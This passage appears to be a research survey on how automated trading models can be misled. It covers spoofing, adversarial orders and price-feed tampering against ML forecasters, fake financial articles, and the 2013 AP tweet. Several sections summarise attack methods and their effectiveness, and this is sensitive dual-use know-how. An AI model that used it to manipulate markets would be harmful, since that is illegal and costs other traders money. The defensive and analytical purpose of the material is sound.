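Placing such an order intending to cancel it is called spoofing. A spoofer who owns shares can place a large buy order, sell the shares as others push up the price, and then cancel the order. Layering is similar but uses many orders on one side of the book. Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020) note that both are illegal. *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the best-known cases, in which Navinder Singh Sarao, an independent trader,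 placed $200 million of orders that bet on a falling market, changed or cancelled them 19,000 times, and made $40 million.

### What a false order costs

A false post costs almost nothing to publish. A false order is a real offer, and if another trader accepts it before the spoofer cancels, the spoofer has to go through with the trade. If an order for x shares has a probability q of being filled, and the spoofer then loses ℓ per share, the expected cost is

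q · x · ℓ

*On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading* (2020), a mathematical analysis, finds that spoofing has little downside when the spoof order is unlikely to be filled. For example, if an order for 2,000 shares has a 1% chance of being filled and would then lose 5 cents per share, the expected loss is $1.

A spoofer who can update orders quickly is less likely to have false orders filled. In simulated markets, Gu and colleagues compared a spoofer who could update orders about every 50 time steps with one who could do so about every 167. The faster one had fewer false orders filled and made 13% to 35% more profit.

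Orders also leave a record. *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of spoofing on the Korea Exchange whose data linked every order and trade to an identified account. Someone who posts false information on social media can hide more easily by opening a new account. But a record of a cancelled order doesn't prove spoofing, because honest traders cancel orders too. Gu and colleagues say spoofing is still widespread partly because intent is hard to prove.

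Sometimes there may be no intent to prove, because trading programs can learn to manipulate the order book without anyone planning it. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024) show this with a mathematical model in *Spoofing and Manipulating*, and they think conditions on Nasdaq favour it.

### Small changes to the order book

Sarao's orders were very large. In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021) tested whether small orders could also fool a forecasting model if a program chose them carefully.

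The experiments used Nasdaq order books for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia from September and October 2019. Each model used one minute of data to predict whether the price would rise, fall or stay about the same ten seconds later. Its input was the average price of the waiting orders at the ten best buy prices and ten best sell prices, weighted by order size.

In the first attack, the program had complete information about the model. It could add orders worth up to $100,000, and it stopped as soon as the forecast became wrong. The table shows the results for one of the three types of model, a neural network with four hidden layers.

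| Stock | Accuracy on clean data | Change with random orders, in points | Change with chosen orders, in points | Average value of chosen orders | Share of the book |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | 36.6% | -3.4 | -29.3 | $24,055 | 0.4% |
| General Electric | 36.9% | -3.2 | -27.0 | $23,853 | 0.4% |
| Nvidia | 35.7% | -1.3 | -8.1 | $49,556 | 2.4% |

The random orders were worth over $2 million, so the choice of orders mattered far more than their size.

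The input was an average, so the genuine orders diluted the false ones, but the forecasts still changed. Ford's shares cost about $9. If the price levels were one cent apart, the furthest order was about 10 cents from the average, and adding 0.4% more shares there would have moved the average by about 0.04 cents. The models were only slightly more accurate than random guessing, which would have been right 33.3% of the time, so a small change in the input could probably have changed many of their forecasts. Real trading models may have the same problem, since Goldblum and colleagues note that profitable ones typically beat simple baselines by only a few points.

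This attack could not happen in practice, because the program saw the whole minute in advance and knew the correct answer. The team therefore also prepared a fixed sequence of orders from past data and tried it on later data and other models. On Ford stock, a sequence prepared using the four-layer network fooled that network 36% of the time, a simpler linear model 12%, and a third model 40%. These percentages cover only the minority of forecasts that were correct before the attack and did not already match the attacker's aim.

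The first attack cost less than $1 on average, before fees, because the price was about as likely to move in the attacker's favour as against it. But Goldblum and colleagues replayed recorded order books, so no other trader could react to the false orders. They did not test any defences or measure the fooled models' trading losses.

The attack looks weaker in a market that reacts. *Adversarial trading* (Miot, 2021) simulated 40 investors and one market maker, a trader who continually offers both to buy and to sell. Small orders chosen to mislead cut the market maker's average profit to 67% of normal, compared with 71% for random orders. The attacker lost about 50,000 on average, while the market maker's normal profit was 177,000. The attacker used a simple method and knew nothing about the market maker's strategy, so a better attack might have done more damage.

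### Altering the price feed

An attacker who can change the data on its way to the trading model doesn't need to place any orders. In *Taking Over the Stock Market* (2021), Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues assumed that the attacker was a dishonest broker or someone who had broken into the broker's data feed. This attacker takes no market risk, but getting that access is much harder than publishing a post.

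The team trained three neural networks on minute-by-minute prices of large US companies from late 2017. The networks predicted whether a share would be higher or lower five minutes later, and were correct about 67% of the time. Using data from three days in January 2018, the team then designed one fixed pattern of small price changes for each network and stock to make the network predict a rise. The changes averaged about 0.02% of the price, or 4 cents on a $141 share.

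The pattern also worked on data from the following six weeks. The networks predicted a rise in more than 92% of cases on average. Half of the test cases were real rises, so an unbiased model would have predicted a rise about half the time without an attack. Random changes of the same size moved the share of predicted rises by no more than two points. The pattern gradually became less effective and was least effective in a week of sharp market falls in early February.

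Patterns made for one network worked almost as well on the other two, with 93% to 95% of forecasts showing a rise for IBM and Apple. The three networks used the same training data and the same code to prepare their input, which Nehemya and colleagues think explains the result. The result is therefore a stronger warning for traders who build on the same open-source code than for firms with their own designs.

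Defences did badly even though the defender knew the exact pattern. One detector missed the altered data, and another caught more of it but raised many false alarms. Retraining the networks on a mixture that included 40% altered examples cut predicted rises under attack from over 90% to about 70%, but it also cut accuracy on clean data from almost 70% to just under 60%.

Nehemya and colleagues also suggest comparing prices from several brokers, though they didn't test this. It is more promising because the attacker would have to alter every feed in the same way. However, the extra feeds cost money, and genuine feeds differ slightly because of faults and timing, so a gap of 4 cents might not stand out.

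None of these results measure how much money a fooled model would lose. *The Ephemeral Threat* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2025) measured the financial effect on a whole trading system. The system used a neural network to forecast the next day's prices for 38 stocks and earned 25% over a 666-day simulation. The attacker could slightly change the price data for one stock on one day, without seeing inside the system. The team assumed small changes because a broker's customers would notice large ones and might leave.

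*SAMLAF* (Apruzzese and Rizvani, 2026), a summary of the project, reports that more than 60% of the changes tested lowered the system's final return. In one example, a change barely moved the forecast but altered a trade, which affected every later decision. Arbitrary changes to trades might lower the return about half the time anyway, and this attacker couldn't tell in advance which changes would do so. The result shows that small errors in the price feed can matter, but not that an attacker could reliably control the damage.

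Research since then has not produced an established defence. *Targeted Manipulation* (2025) describes work on attacks against financial price series as at an early stage, and notes that changes to a price series are easier to notice than changes to an image. The survey *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026) finds no effective method of detection or defence in the work it reviews on price-series attacks.

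### Traders who learn from the order book

Spoofing works only on traders who use the order book. Wang and colleagues studied the consequences in simulated markets with 28 or 65 traders, extending an earlier model by Wang and Wellman.

Their traders used one of two kinds of strategy. "Zero intelligence" traders set their prices from their own estimate of the share's value plus a random margin. At most, they also checked the current best prices. Learning traders also used recent orders to estimate the chance that an offer at each price would succeed. For an offer to buy at price P, the estimate was

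f(P) = s / (s + r)

Here s is the number of past offers to buy at P or less that succeeded, plus the number of offers to sell at P or less, and r is the number of offers to buy at P or more that failed.

Suppose s is 8 and r is 4, so the trader estimates a 67% chance of success. The spoofer adds an order to buy 200 shares at a price slightly above P, but below the best bid. The trader counts all 200 as failed offers, and its estimate drops to 8/212, or 4%. Buyers seem to have to pay more, so the trader raises its offer and the market price goes up. The spoofer's order never trades, because the genuine offer above it always trades first.

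Wang and colleagues first let the traders choose among 11 strategies in markets without a spoofer and looked for combinations in which no trader would gain by switching. They tried nine sets of market conditions at each market size. Some or all traders chose to learn in all but two cases, both in the smaller market. In most cases, the traders together earned more than when learning was unavailable, and prices were closer to the share's true value.

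The team then added a spoofer while the traders kept their strategies, and prices rose above their normal level. The learning traders' combined earnings fell by an average of 184 in the smaller market and 238 in the larger one, while the others gained 19 and 40. *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) reports a similar pattern from a different simulation, in which ten traders who used the order book lost money to a spoofer. Larger false orders did more harm, up to a limit.

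This is the clearest case in which using more data makes trading algorithms vulnerable, because the orders that helped the learning traders set better prices were also the ones a spoofer could fake.

When Wang and colleagues let the traders change strategy in response to the spoofer, fewer chose to learn from the order book, but some still did, so the spoofer could keep misleading them. For these traders, the information in the genuine orders was worth more than the losses from the false ones. The market still did better than one without any learning traders, though not as well as one without a spoofer.

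Ignoring the order book is therefore a reliable but often expensive defence against spoofing. Wang and colleagues also tested a compromise in which the exchange hides the few best prices on each side of the book. This makes it harder to place a convincing false order that won't be filled. Hiding these prices reduced the harm from spoofing under some market conditions, and spoofers who tried to find the hidden prices spent more than they gained. Wang and colleagues also designed trading strategies that ignore only the price levels where false orders are most likely.

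### Whether heavy trading protects

A deeper book should make the signal harder to move. If D shares are waiting on each side, the number of extra shares needed to create an imbalance of I is

x = 2 · D · I / (1 − I)

To create an imbalance of 0.5, a spoofer needs an order of 2,000 shares when D is 1,000 and 20,000 when D is 10,000. A deeper book dilutes a fake order in the same way that more headlines dilute a fixed number of false ones in an average. But spoofers get their money back when they cancel the order, so a deeper book raises the capital needed and the possible loss more than it raises the usual cost.

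Depth, the number of shares still waiting to trade, is also different from trading volume, the number that have changed hands. A stock can trade heavily with few shares waiting at any one moment.

Gu and colleagues measured how spoofing is affected by liquidity, meaning how easily traders can trade large amounts without moving the price. They simulated nine markets that differed only in where a market maker placed its orders, and tried three spoofing strategies in each. In the most liquid markets, spoofing hardly raised the price and was much less profitable and less harmful to other traders. The spoofer did best by offering its own shares at 10 price steps above their estimated value in the most liquid market and 140 steps above it in the least liquid.

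The protection came from how close the market maker's orders were to the share's value, which varied across the nine markets. In every market, the market maker had only about eight single-share orders on each side, far fewer than the 200 shares in the spoofer's order. When its orders were close to the share's value, learning traders could see that they could still buy cheaply. Those orders also undercut the spoofer's attempts to sell at a higher price.

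All three strategies still made a profit in every market, but in the liquid markets the spoofer behaved much like an ordinary trader, selling often for a small gain. Gu and colleagues did not run the same trader without its false orders, so some of that profit may not have come from spoofing.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern. The order book in their larger market was deeper, with an average of 30 shares on each side compared with 12 in the smaller market. The learning traders' loss was about 0.5% of the most that all traders could have earned in the larger market, and 1.0% in the smaller one. But the larger market also had more traders, so depth may not be the only cause. In both markets, the researchers assumed that the spoofer reacted instantly and that its false orders never filled, so they could not measure whether depth changes the risk of those orders filling.

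In Goldblum and colleagues' tests, Nvidia was much harder to attack than Ford despite having about one fifth of its trading volume, which is evidence against the idea that heavy trading protects a stock. The reason is probably Nvidia's share price of about $180. An attacker could change the order book only in whole shares, and $100,000 bought far fewer shares of Nvidia than of Ford. Three stocks are too few to separate the effect of volume from that of price.

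Nehemya and colleagues write that Goldblum's method works only on stocks with low trading volume, because a busy order book would change before the attacker had finished. That is plausible for a real market, but they did not test it, and the method had worked best on the more heavily traded stocks.

Evidence from real markets is mixed. The Korean study found that spoofers usually chose volatile stocks of smaller companies. Research on index futures in Taiwan found that spoofing was profitable and more likely when trading was busy, according to *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025). Gu and colleagues also cite a simulation in which liquidity helped the spoofer complete the profitable trade faster. The Korean and Taiwanese findings can both be true, since the first compares companies and the second compares different times in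 a single market. They also reflect spoofers' choices, which depend on expected profit and the risk of getting caught as well as on how easily the signal moves.

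## What market studies find about false news and machine-read news

In a laboratory, researchers can plant a news item, see how a trading model reacts, and rerun the same day without it. They can't rerun a day in a real market, where trade records seldom show which orders came from a program and nobody has a complete list of the false stories.

The missing false stories also distort the comparison. Researchers compare the reaction to known fakes with the reaction to genuine articles, so any fake that nobody has exposed gets counted as genuine. If fakes move trading by d more than genuine articles do, and a share u of the supposedly genuine articles are really undetected fakes, researchers will measure a difference of only

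d · (1 − u)

If a tenth of the comparison group is fake, a true difference of 50% will look like 45%. The known fakes may also be unusual, because careless authors are easier to catch.

Software can find more suspected fakes, but it also makes mistakes. In *The ripple effect*, Fedorova, Ledyaeva and Stepanov used machine learning to build a set of fake news from public sources and studied its influence on short-term stock returns. Results from such a set depend on how well the software separates false stories from true ones.

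No study in this section shows both that the news was false and that programs traded on it. Von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa identified reactions to a machine's score of the news, but the news was genuine. The other teams studied articles known or suspected to be false, but their results don't show whether programs or people made the trades.

### Mistakes in a news-scoring service

RavenPack launched its fast news scores in April 2009 and also ran each version of its software on older articles dating back to February 2004. Von Beschwitz and colleagues compared the versions to find mistakes.

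The study covers two kinds of mistake. In a false alarm, the old software gave an article a relevance score of at least 90, RavenPack's recommended minimum, and the new software rated it lower. In a miss, the old software rated a relevant article below 90 or didn't connect it to the company at all.

The figures below come from the 2015 version of the study, which covers US shares from February 2004 to September 2012. The team used only articles published during trading hours, excluding the first and last 20 minutes of the day, and dropped any article that followed another about the same company within 15 minutes. To separate programs from people, they looked at the first five seconds after each article, which is too short for a person to read it and trade.

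The 20,588 false alarms include those from before the launch, which served as the comparison group because traders could not have reacted to scores that didn't exist yet. After the launch, prices moved about 0.5 basis points (0.005%) further in the direction of the score within five seconds, or half a cent on a $100 share.

On the team's chart of average prices, the move began to reverse after about 30 seconds and had mostly disappeared after two minutes. The statistical evidence for this reversal is weaker than for the initial move. The estimated change between 6 and 120 seconds is about -0.6 basis points, roughly enough to cancel the first move, but the 95% confidence interval is about -1.6 to +0.3, which includes zero, so there may have been no reversal.

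That estimate also compares two periods, so a negative number doesn't necessarily mean that prices reversed. Between 6 and 120 seconds, prices moved about 1.5 basis points in the direction of the article's sentiment before the launch and about 0.9 after it. The chart showing this drop doesn't adjust for other differences between the articles.

The misses are a better comparison, because the new software rated them as highly as the articles the old software had scored correctly. After the launch there were 7,342 misses and 314,570 correctly scored articles. The table shows how much stronger the reaction was to correctly scored articles than to misses.

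| Reaction in the first five seconds | After the launch | Before the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Price move in the direction of the score | 0.45 basis points | 0.11 basis points |
| Share of the two-minute price movement | 1.3 percentage points | 0.0 |
| Share of the two-minute trading volume | 0.5 percentage points | 0.0 |

None of the differences before the launch is statistically significant. This suggests that the scores caused the later differences, and that the correctly scored articles were not simply more important. The similar effects of the two kinds of mistake also support this. Wrongly telling traders that an article mattered moved the price by about 0.5 basis points, and failing to tell them about one that did matter reduced the move by about the same amount.

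These effects are small. A move of 0.5 basis points is worth $50 on a $1 million position, before trading costs. Even so, CAIA Association's *Inaccurate News Analytics*, an article for investment professionals, suggests that a smarter program could make a lot of money in the 30 seconds before the correction. A few mistakes may have had much larger effects, since the price didn't change in the first five seconds after the typical relevant article.

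RavenPack's scores had a 57% to 100% larger effect on the five-second return in industries where they had predicted prices unusually well over the previous six months (one standard deviation better than average). Traders, or their programs, had apparently learned where the scores were reliable.

The scores also made shares temporarily harder to trade. In the five seconds after a correctly scored article, trading costs rose more than after a miss. Von Beschwitz and colleagues think other traders became wary of dealing with someone who had faster information. A planted story that a scoring service picked up would probably make shares harder to trade in the same way, so each order would move the price further.

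The effect was greatest for press releases. In the 2018 version, von Beschwitz and colleagues attributed this to press releases being timelier and easier for programs to interpret. Both qualities would also help a forger, and the fake Emulex announcement was a press release.

This is the closest market evidence on trading models because it isolates how programs respond to a wrong input, using real prices and hundreds of thousands of articles. But it covers only one service. Other firms sold similar scores and some traders built their own, so von Beschwitz and colleagues expect the total effect of machine-read news to be much larger. The data also end in 2012. Today's language models may make fewer mistakes about relevance, since Wang and Saxena's agent changed only 7% of its decisions when a false item named another company.

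### Why a planted story is harder to correct

When RavenPack issued a false alarm, anyone who opened the article could see that it had little to do with the company. Someone who reads a planted report of a chief executive's arrest has to look elsewhere for evidence that it's false. In the United Airlines and tariff episodes, a denial took more than 20 minutes to reach the market. The 30 seconds it took to correct RavenPack's false alarms is therefore closer to a best case than to a typical time for correcting false news.

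A scoring mistake also misleads only the traders who use that score, whereas a convincing false story can mislead users of every scoring service and human readers at the same time. When one service makes a mistake, its rivals may still score the article correctly, and people can read it for themselves.

The size of the price distortion doesn't generalize to planted stories either. RavenPack's mistakes involved ordinary articles, most of which would have had little effect on the price even if they had been relevant. Someone who plants a story can choose an event that would move the price a lot if it were true. United's shares fell about 75%, or 7,500 basis points, compared with 0.5 basis points for the average false alarm.

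Traders learn to give less weight to a service that often errs, which limits the harm from its next mistake. This protects them less against an attacker, who can use a channel whose record is excellent until the attack. RavenPack's scores moved prices most in the industries where they were most accurate.

CAIA Association quotes von Beschwitz and colleagues as saying the market seems "quite resilient" to inaccurate news analytics. Their results support that claim for accidental mistakes about an article's relevance, but don't show how the market would handle a false article that was scored accurately.

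### Paid articles about small companies

In the best-documented case of deliberate deception, promoters paid authors to praise companies on websites where investors publish their own analysis. Many of the articles were part of pump-and-dump schemes, in which promoters talk up a share they own and then sell it. Rick Pearson, an industry whistleblower, collected examples undercover, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US regulator of share trading, took action.

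*Social Media and Financial News Manipulation* (Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner, 2023) studies fake articles about companies. A more detailed earlier version, *Fake News* (2019), compares 171 fake articles by 20 writers about 47 companies with genuine articles that appeared on the same platform at the same time.

In the three days after publication, abnormal trading volume (trading beyond a share's usual level) rose by over 50% more for fake articles than for genuine ones, and company-specific volatility rose by about 40% more. Both effects appeared mainly in small companies and were larger where individual investors owned more of the shares. People also clicked on the fake articles more often and read them more.

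Among the smallest tenth of companies by New York Stock Exchange standards, share prices rose by an average of 8% over the six months after a fake article. Over the course of a year, they fell to 2.5% below where they had started.

The whole 8% should not be attributed to the articles. Small companies were more likely to issue press releases and regulatory filings around the time of the fake articles, which Kogan and colleagues see as a sign of a coordinated campaign. They also found evidence that company insiders had positioned themselves to profit. Promoters may also have picked shares they already expected to rise.

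A model that checked the article against other kinds of data might have found an upbeat press release, a recent filing and a rising share price, all produced by the same campaign. It could even have made money by buying shares because of the article and selling them in time, and then the mistake would not have been visible in its trading record.

To study more than 47 companies, the team collected 203,545 articles from the investing website Seeking Alpha and 147,916 from a competitor, Motley Fool. They used software that looks for signs of deception in wording, and adjusted it using the known fakes. The software rarely misjudged the known articles, but that accuracy required leaving most of the larger collection unclassified. It labelled 2.8% of the articles as fake.

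In this larger collection, the price effects for the smallest companies followed the same pattern but were much weaker, and large companies showed no price effect. Labelling errors may be part of the reason. Nearly all the articles were genuine, so if the software wrongly labelled only 1% of the genuine ones as fake, those would make up about a third of all the articles it labelled fake.

Neither collection shows how many of the trades came from programs, but the link with individual ownership suggests that people made many of them. Professional investors may have reacted too. In a 2015 survey cited by Kogan and colleagues, 48% of institutional investors said they used social media to read timely news.

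### Whether traders discount fake articles

In *Fake News, Investor Attention, and Market Reaction*, Clarke, Chen and colleagues (2021) came to the more reassuring conclusion that the market appears to price fake news correctly. They also used Seeking Alpha articles from stock promotion schemes, which the SEC cracked down on in April 2017. Like Kogan and colleagues, they found that fake articles attracted more attention than genuine ones. But trading volume rose less after a fake article than after a genuine one, and the price reaction was smaller.

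In the published version of the study, both trading volume and price reacted to the false information, so at least some investors did not disregard it. Advisor Perspectives' 2018 article *Does Fake News Move the Stock Market* had reported, based on an earlier draft, that investors were smart enough to do so.

Kogan and colleagues found that trading volume rose more after fake articles than after genuine ones, while Clarke and colleagues found that it rose less. Both teams studied the SEC's action against paid promotion on Seeking Alpha, so their samples probably overlap, and the disagreement is more likely to come from which genuine articles they chose for comparison. An article about a small company might seem important compared with articles about other small companies, but trivial compared with one about Apple's results. Kogan and colleagues say they controlled for other influences on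 volume, but different controls can give different results.

The price findings are easier to reconcile. Clarke and colleagues compare price reactions to fake and genuine news, while the 8% rise in Kogan and colleagues' study built up over six months in the smallest companies. An 8% rise spread evenly over about 126 trading days is 0.06% a day, or about 0.2% in three days. A reaction that small would be hard to see in a volatile share, so prices could respond weakly to each fake article when it appeared and still drift far from their proper level.

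Liu and Moss (2024), in *The Role of Accounting Information in an Era of Fake News*, give a third reading of the evidence, citing a 2022 version of Kogan and colleagues' work as showing that investors react as strongly to fake financial news as to real news. The safest conclusion for a trading model is that fake articles drew at least some reaction, and that a muted first reaction did not prevent a lasting distortion in very small companies.

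It is unclear how prices discounted the fake articles, if they did. Clarke and colleagues found no evidence that people who commented on the articles could recognise the fakes, and Seeking Alpha's editors had only a modest ability to do so. Investors may have given little weight to any article by an unknown author about a company they had never heard of.

Machine learning did better, and Clarke and colleagues report that it could identify the fakes. But their programs had information that traders lacked when the articles appeared. Kogan and colleagues point out that nobody could have built their own software then, because the known fakes needed to adjust it had not yet been exposed. A detector trained on fakes from one scandal may also miss those in the next if their authors write differently.

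### Less trading on genuine news

Kogan and colleagues used news of the investigation to study false news without deciding which articles were false. They looked at trading after all articles on the platforms, and compared the periods before and after the public learned about the paid promotion. In the 2019 version of their paper, the trading volume that followed articles fell by 5.2% between the two periods. It also fell for articles on Motley Fool, which was not part of the investigation.

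The published version focuses on individual investors, who traded less on all news from the platforms, including legitimate news. For small companies, volume fell by 23.5% and price volatility by 1.3%.

Readers had become more suspicious and used the words "fake" and "fraud" more often in their comments, but those words did not predict which articles were fake.

Trading did not fall in the same way after articles in the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times*, or after company filings and press releases, so a general decline in trading on news is an unlikely explanation. Kogan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't completely rule out a trend that affected only social media.

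A trading model could lose money from this change even if it never read a false article. Suppose it had learned from earlier data how much buying usually follows a favourable article about a small company. After the exposure, an equally favourable article would attract fewer buyers, even if it was accurate. More years of old data would make the model more confident in a pattern that no longer held.

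### False claims about company accounts

The promoters in the SEC case mostly wanted prices to rise, but attackers can also profit from a fall. In 2018 someone writing as Rota Fortunae published an article on Seeking Alpha about Farmland Partners, a US real estate company. It alleged that 310% of the company's 2017 earnings might be made up and that the company was at significant risk of insolvency. Taken literally, the first claim means that the company had lost 2.1 times the profit it reported. Farmland Partners called the allegations false and materially misleading, but its share price fell by about 40%.

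University of Colorado Boulder's *The rising threat of fake news in financial markets* (March 2025) reports a case in which the people behind an article had already bet that the share price would fall. It also describes findings by Liu and Moss, who analysed 125,475 articles from Seeking Alpha and similar platforms and define fake news as false or misleading information intended to deceive.

About 57% of the fake articles discussed accounting, compared with 88% of the genuine ones. A program could use that difference, but it is weak evidence by itself. If 2.8% of articles are fake, as Kogan and colleagues estimated with software for a similar collection, a model that rejected every article that doesn't discuss accounting would throw out roughly ten genuine articles for every fake.

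Liu and Moss found that people who wrote fake news preferred to target companies that were hard to understand, with complicated accounts and little guidance about future results. These writers also published more fake news in the days before quarterly results, when investors pay close attention and are most uncertain. The fake news lost its effect once the results were out.

This is the best support in these studies for the idea that another kind of data can correct false news, but the same thing could happen if the results simply gave investors something more important to think about. The accounts can disprove a false figure for last quarter's sales, but they are less useful against an accusation that the company invented its earnings, because the company wrote them. A cautious investor might want an auditor's or a court's findings, which can take much longer.

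Writers of false news tended to pick companies with complicated accounts in the few days before their results, so a firm with a limited budget for human review could sensibly spend it on those companies at those times.

### Company size, news coverage and ease of trading

Kogan and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that larger companies are better protected. They found that fake articles distorted prices at the smallest companies but not at large ones. The evidence for large companies is weaker because every company that paid for the known fakes was small, so that result relies entirely on software to identify which articles were fake.

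Promoters may have avoided large companies because they expected paid articles about them to fail, which would itself be a sign of protection. But the owners of a small company have more reason to pay for attention, since few investors have heard of it, and this could also explain why there were no paid articles about large companies.

Kogan and colleagues suggest that reliable information is harder to obtain for small companies, but the size comparison alone can't show that this explains the difference between small and large companies. Large companies also tend to have more news coverage, more professional investors and shares that are easier to trade. Kogan and colleagues tested individual ownership separately and found that trading responded more where it was higher. This fits Tetlock's finding that reversals after stale news were larger where individual investors were more active.

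They also found stronger effects for fake articles with more readers. Readership measures how widely the false news circulated, so this result is not evidence about the effect of genuine coverage. To isolate that effect, researchers would need to compare fake articles about companies that were similar in size and ownership but differed in how many genuine stories they received that week.

Von Beschwitz and colleagues' main tests don't answer the question either. They adjust the average effect for company size and ease of trading, but don't compare the effect in large and small companies. They also drop articles that followed another within 15 minutes, which leaves out the moments when coverage was heaviest. Clarke and colleagues mainly compare fake articles with genuine ones, and Liu and Moss's findings about complicated accounts concern which companies attackers choose. A company can be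 a popular target even if its price reacts no more to each false article than other companies' prices do.

Size has not protected companies from every kind of false news. United was a major airline with plenty of press coverage, and the 2013 tweet from the Associated Press account briefly moved the whole US market. Both stories reported a specific, urgent event and seemed to come from an established news organisation. A promotional article about a large company is only one of many opinions available, including those of professional analysts, but there may be nothing to contradict a false bankruptcy report until someone contacts the company.

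## Whether other traders correct the error or repeat it

A company may need 20 minutes to deny a false bankruptcy report, but a trader who doubts the report can immediately buy the shares others are selling. If enough traders do this, the price recovers.

When other traders correct an error, they protect the price better than they protect the trading model that was fooled. Suppose a model sells its shares at $90 because of a false report, and other traders then push the price back to $100. Buying the shares back now costs the model $10 more per share than it received, and that $10 is the other traders' profit.

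### What it takes to trade against a false report

The first requirement is some confidence that the report is false. Suppose a share is worth $100 if the report is false and $60 if it is true. A trader who puts the probability that it is false at π makes money on average by buying at price P if

π > (P − 60) / 40

At $90 the trader must be more than 75% sure, but at $70 just over 25% is enough. A large error therefore attracts buyers who are only guessing, while a small one may last until someone has checked the facts. If United Airlines' shares were worth $12 without a bankruptcy and nothing with one, a buyer at $3 also needed only a 25% chance that the bankruptcy report was false.

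The trader also needs enough money to wait. Someone who has $20,000 and borrows $80,000 to buy shares at $90 loses half of their own money if the price drops to $81. Even if the report is false and the price would have recovered within the hour, the lender may then force a sale, which pushes the price down further.

Other traders may repeat the error without having read the report. Trend-following programs sell because the price is falling, and stop-loss orders sell automatically if it drops to a level the investor chose. Risk Management Magazine's *Too Fast for the Market* (2013) points out that these orders can cause the losses they are meant to limit, because the price may rebound before the investor can buy back.

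A simple formula shows how the two groups interact. Suppose the false report alone would lower the price by d. For every 1% that the price falls in total, trend followers sell enough to lower it by another a%, and traders who doubt the report buy enough to raise it by c%. The total fall, D, is then

D = d + a·D − c·D, which gives D = d / (1 − a + c)

With d = 1% and a = 0.5, the price falls by 2% if nobody buys against the move (c = 0), by 1% if c is 0.5, and by 0.5% if c is 1.5. In a real market, a and c change from minute to minute, but the formula shows why a fall can grow when buyers withdraw, even if nobody else has started to believe the report.

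### The Associated Press tweet of 23 April 2013

On that Tuesday, hackers used the Associated Press (AP) Twitter account to falsely report that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Users retweeted the message 4,000 times in less than five minutes, according to R&D World.

Gandel (2013), in *Tweet Retreat*, gives the time of the tweet as 1:07:50 pm. The blogger Brown, in *Twitter caused the Stock Market to Crash! (not really)*, used price charts to work out what followed. By his account, the sell-off began about two minutes after the tweet, and S&P 500 futures lost about 16 points in two to three minutes but were back at their earlier level within six minutes of the tweet.

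The Week's *How Twitter fueled a market swoon* reports that the S&P 500 fell 0.9%, temporarily erasing $136 billion of its value. WatersTechnology's *2013 Review* gives $121 billion and reports that oil prices and US bond yields also fell, while Scientific American's *Twitter Twaddle and the Psychology of Crying (Screaming) Wolf* mentions losses of up to $200 billion. If $136 billion was 0.9% of the index, the whole index was worth about $15.1 trillion, and a $200 billion loss would have been a fall of 1.3%. The $200 billion estimate therefore either includes other shares or is too high.

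These figures overstate what investors lost, because they apply the lowest price to every share in the index, although only a small part of the shares can have changed hands in those few minutes. Prices had recovered by about 1:14, so only investors who sold during the fall lost money, including anyone whose stop-loss order went off. Eric Hunsader, who ran the market research firm Nanex, told Gandel that such episodes cause many "paper cuts" but ruin nobody.

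AP quickly said the tweet was fake, which was easy to check because reporters work at the White House every day. FinTech Futures' *Twitter shakes up market* credits the phone lines and messaging systems that let traders share information.

United's denial was also public less than half an hour after the old bankruptcy story went out, but its shares took more than a week to recover, so a quick denial can't fully explain the index's quick recovery after the tweet. One possible difference is the number of traders able to correct the price. Many firms trade the whole index all day and could buy it as soon as they doubted the tweet, but fewer are ready to value a single airline. Corrections were even slower for the smallest companies, whose prices took months to reverse after fake articles.

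### Whether programs that read news caused the fall

FinTech Futures blames algorithms for treating a rumour as true when people would have doubted it. Scientific American cites a similar *Wall Street Journal* account, in which large institutions' news-scanning programs treated the tweet as true.

Some programs could certainly have read it. According to Gandel, the technology company StreamBase had let high-speed trading firms feed tweets into their programs since 2009. Dow Jones and Thomson Reuters sold news in a form that programs could score, although it isn't clear that their feeds included Twitter. In 2012, Harvard professor Chris Malloy estimated that nearly a third of high-frequency trading firms (firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second) were evaluating whether to use sources such as news articles. Those firms may not have been trading on news yet.

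The best evidence against the claim is the timing. Hunsader found that the first high-frequency firms reacted 15 seconds after the tweet, whereas most trading programs respond within milliseconds. He added that most programs that use news respond only to specific events, such as the monthly jobs figures, and concluded that people made the first trades. His view carries some weight because he was a critic of these firms and compared their programs to lemmings in the same interview.

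But 15 seconds is long enough for a person to read one sentence and sell, or for a program to wait for a certain number of retweets, so it doesn't show whether people or programs were selling. Brown's figure of two minutes is hard to reconcile with 15 seconds unless the first trades were small and the main sell-off came later.

There is better evidence for two other ways programs made the fall worse. Gandel reports that programs designed to follow the market probably joined the selling once it had started. High-frequency firms also stopped trading. The Master Tech Blog's *How many HFT firms actually use Twitter* (2013), a repost of a *Businessweek* article from the day after the tweet, describes a consensus that a handful of algorithms sold first. High-frequency firms then backed out as prices fell, and liquidity dried up. Hunsader said that 20% of the market's trading volume disappeared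 in 20 seconds, a faster retreat than in the "flash crash" of May 2010.

A firm may withdraw its orders without believing the false report or even knowing about it, simply because prices are moving for a reason it can't identify. Suppose buyers are waiting for 1,000 shares at each one-cent step below the current price. A sale of 5,000 shares then lowers the price by 5 cents. If a fifth of the waiting orders disappear, the same sale lowers it by 6.25 cents. A withdrawal of that size would have made the fall about a quarter larger, but selling was still needed to cause it. The effect would have been greater if the missing orders were mostly those closest to the current price.

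The tweet is weak evidence that news-reading programs can crash a market by themselves. R&D World, reporting on a study of the episode, writes that nobody knows for sure what caused the crash. Wang and Saxena know of no published estimate of how many automated readers took part. The episode is stronger evidence that a program can lose money because of false news it never reads. A program that followed price trends, or had a stop-loss order just below the market price, could have sold near the bottom without any connection to Twitter.

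### When many models make the same mistake

Every sale needs a buyer, so a market works best when traders disagree. Wang and Saxena argue that people used to provide this disagreement by reacting differently to the same report. LLM trading agents may disagree less, because thousands of them could read the same public feeds through the same few language models, which learned from similar text what a credible report looks like.

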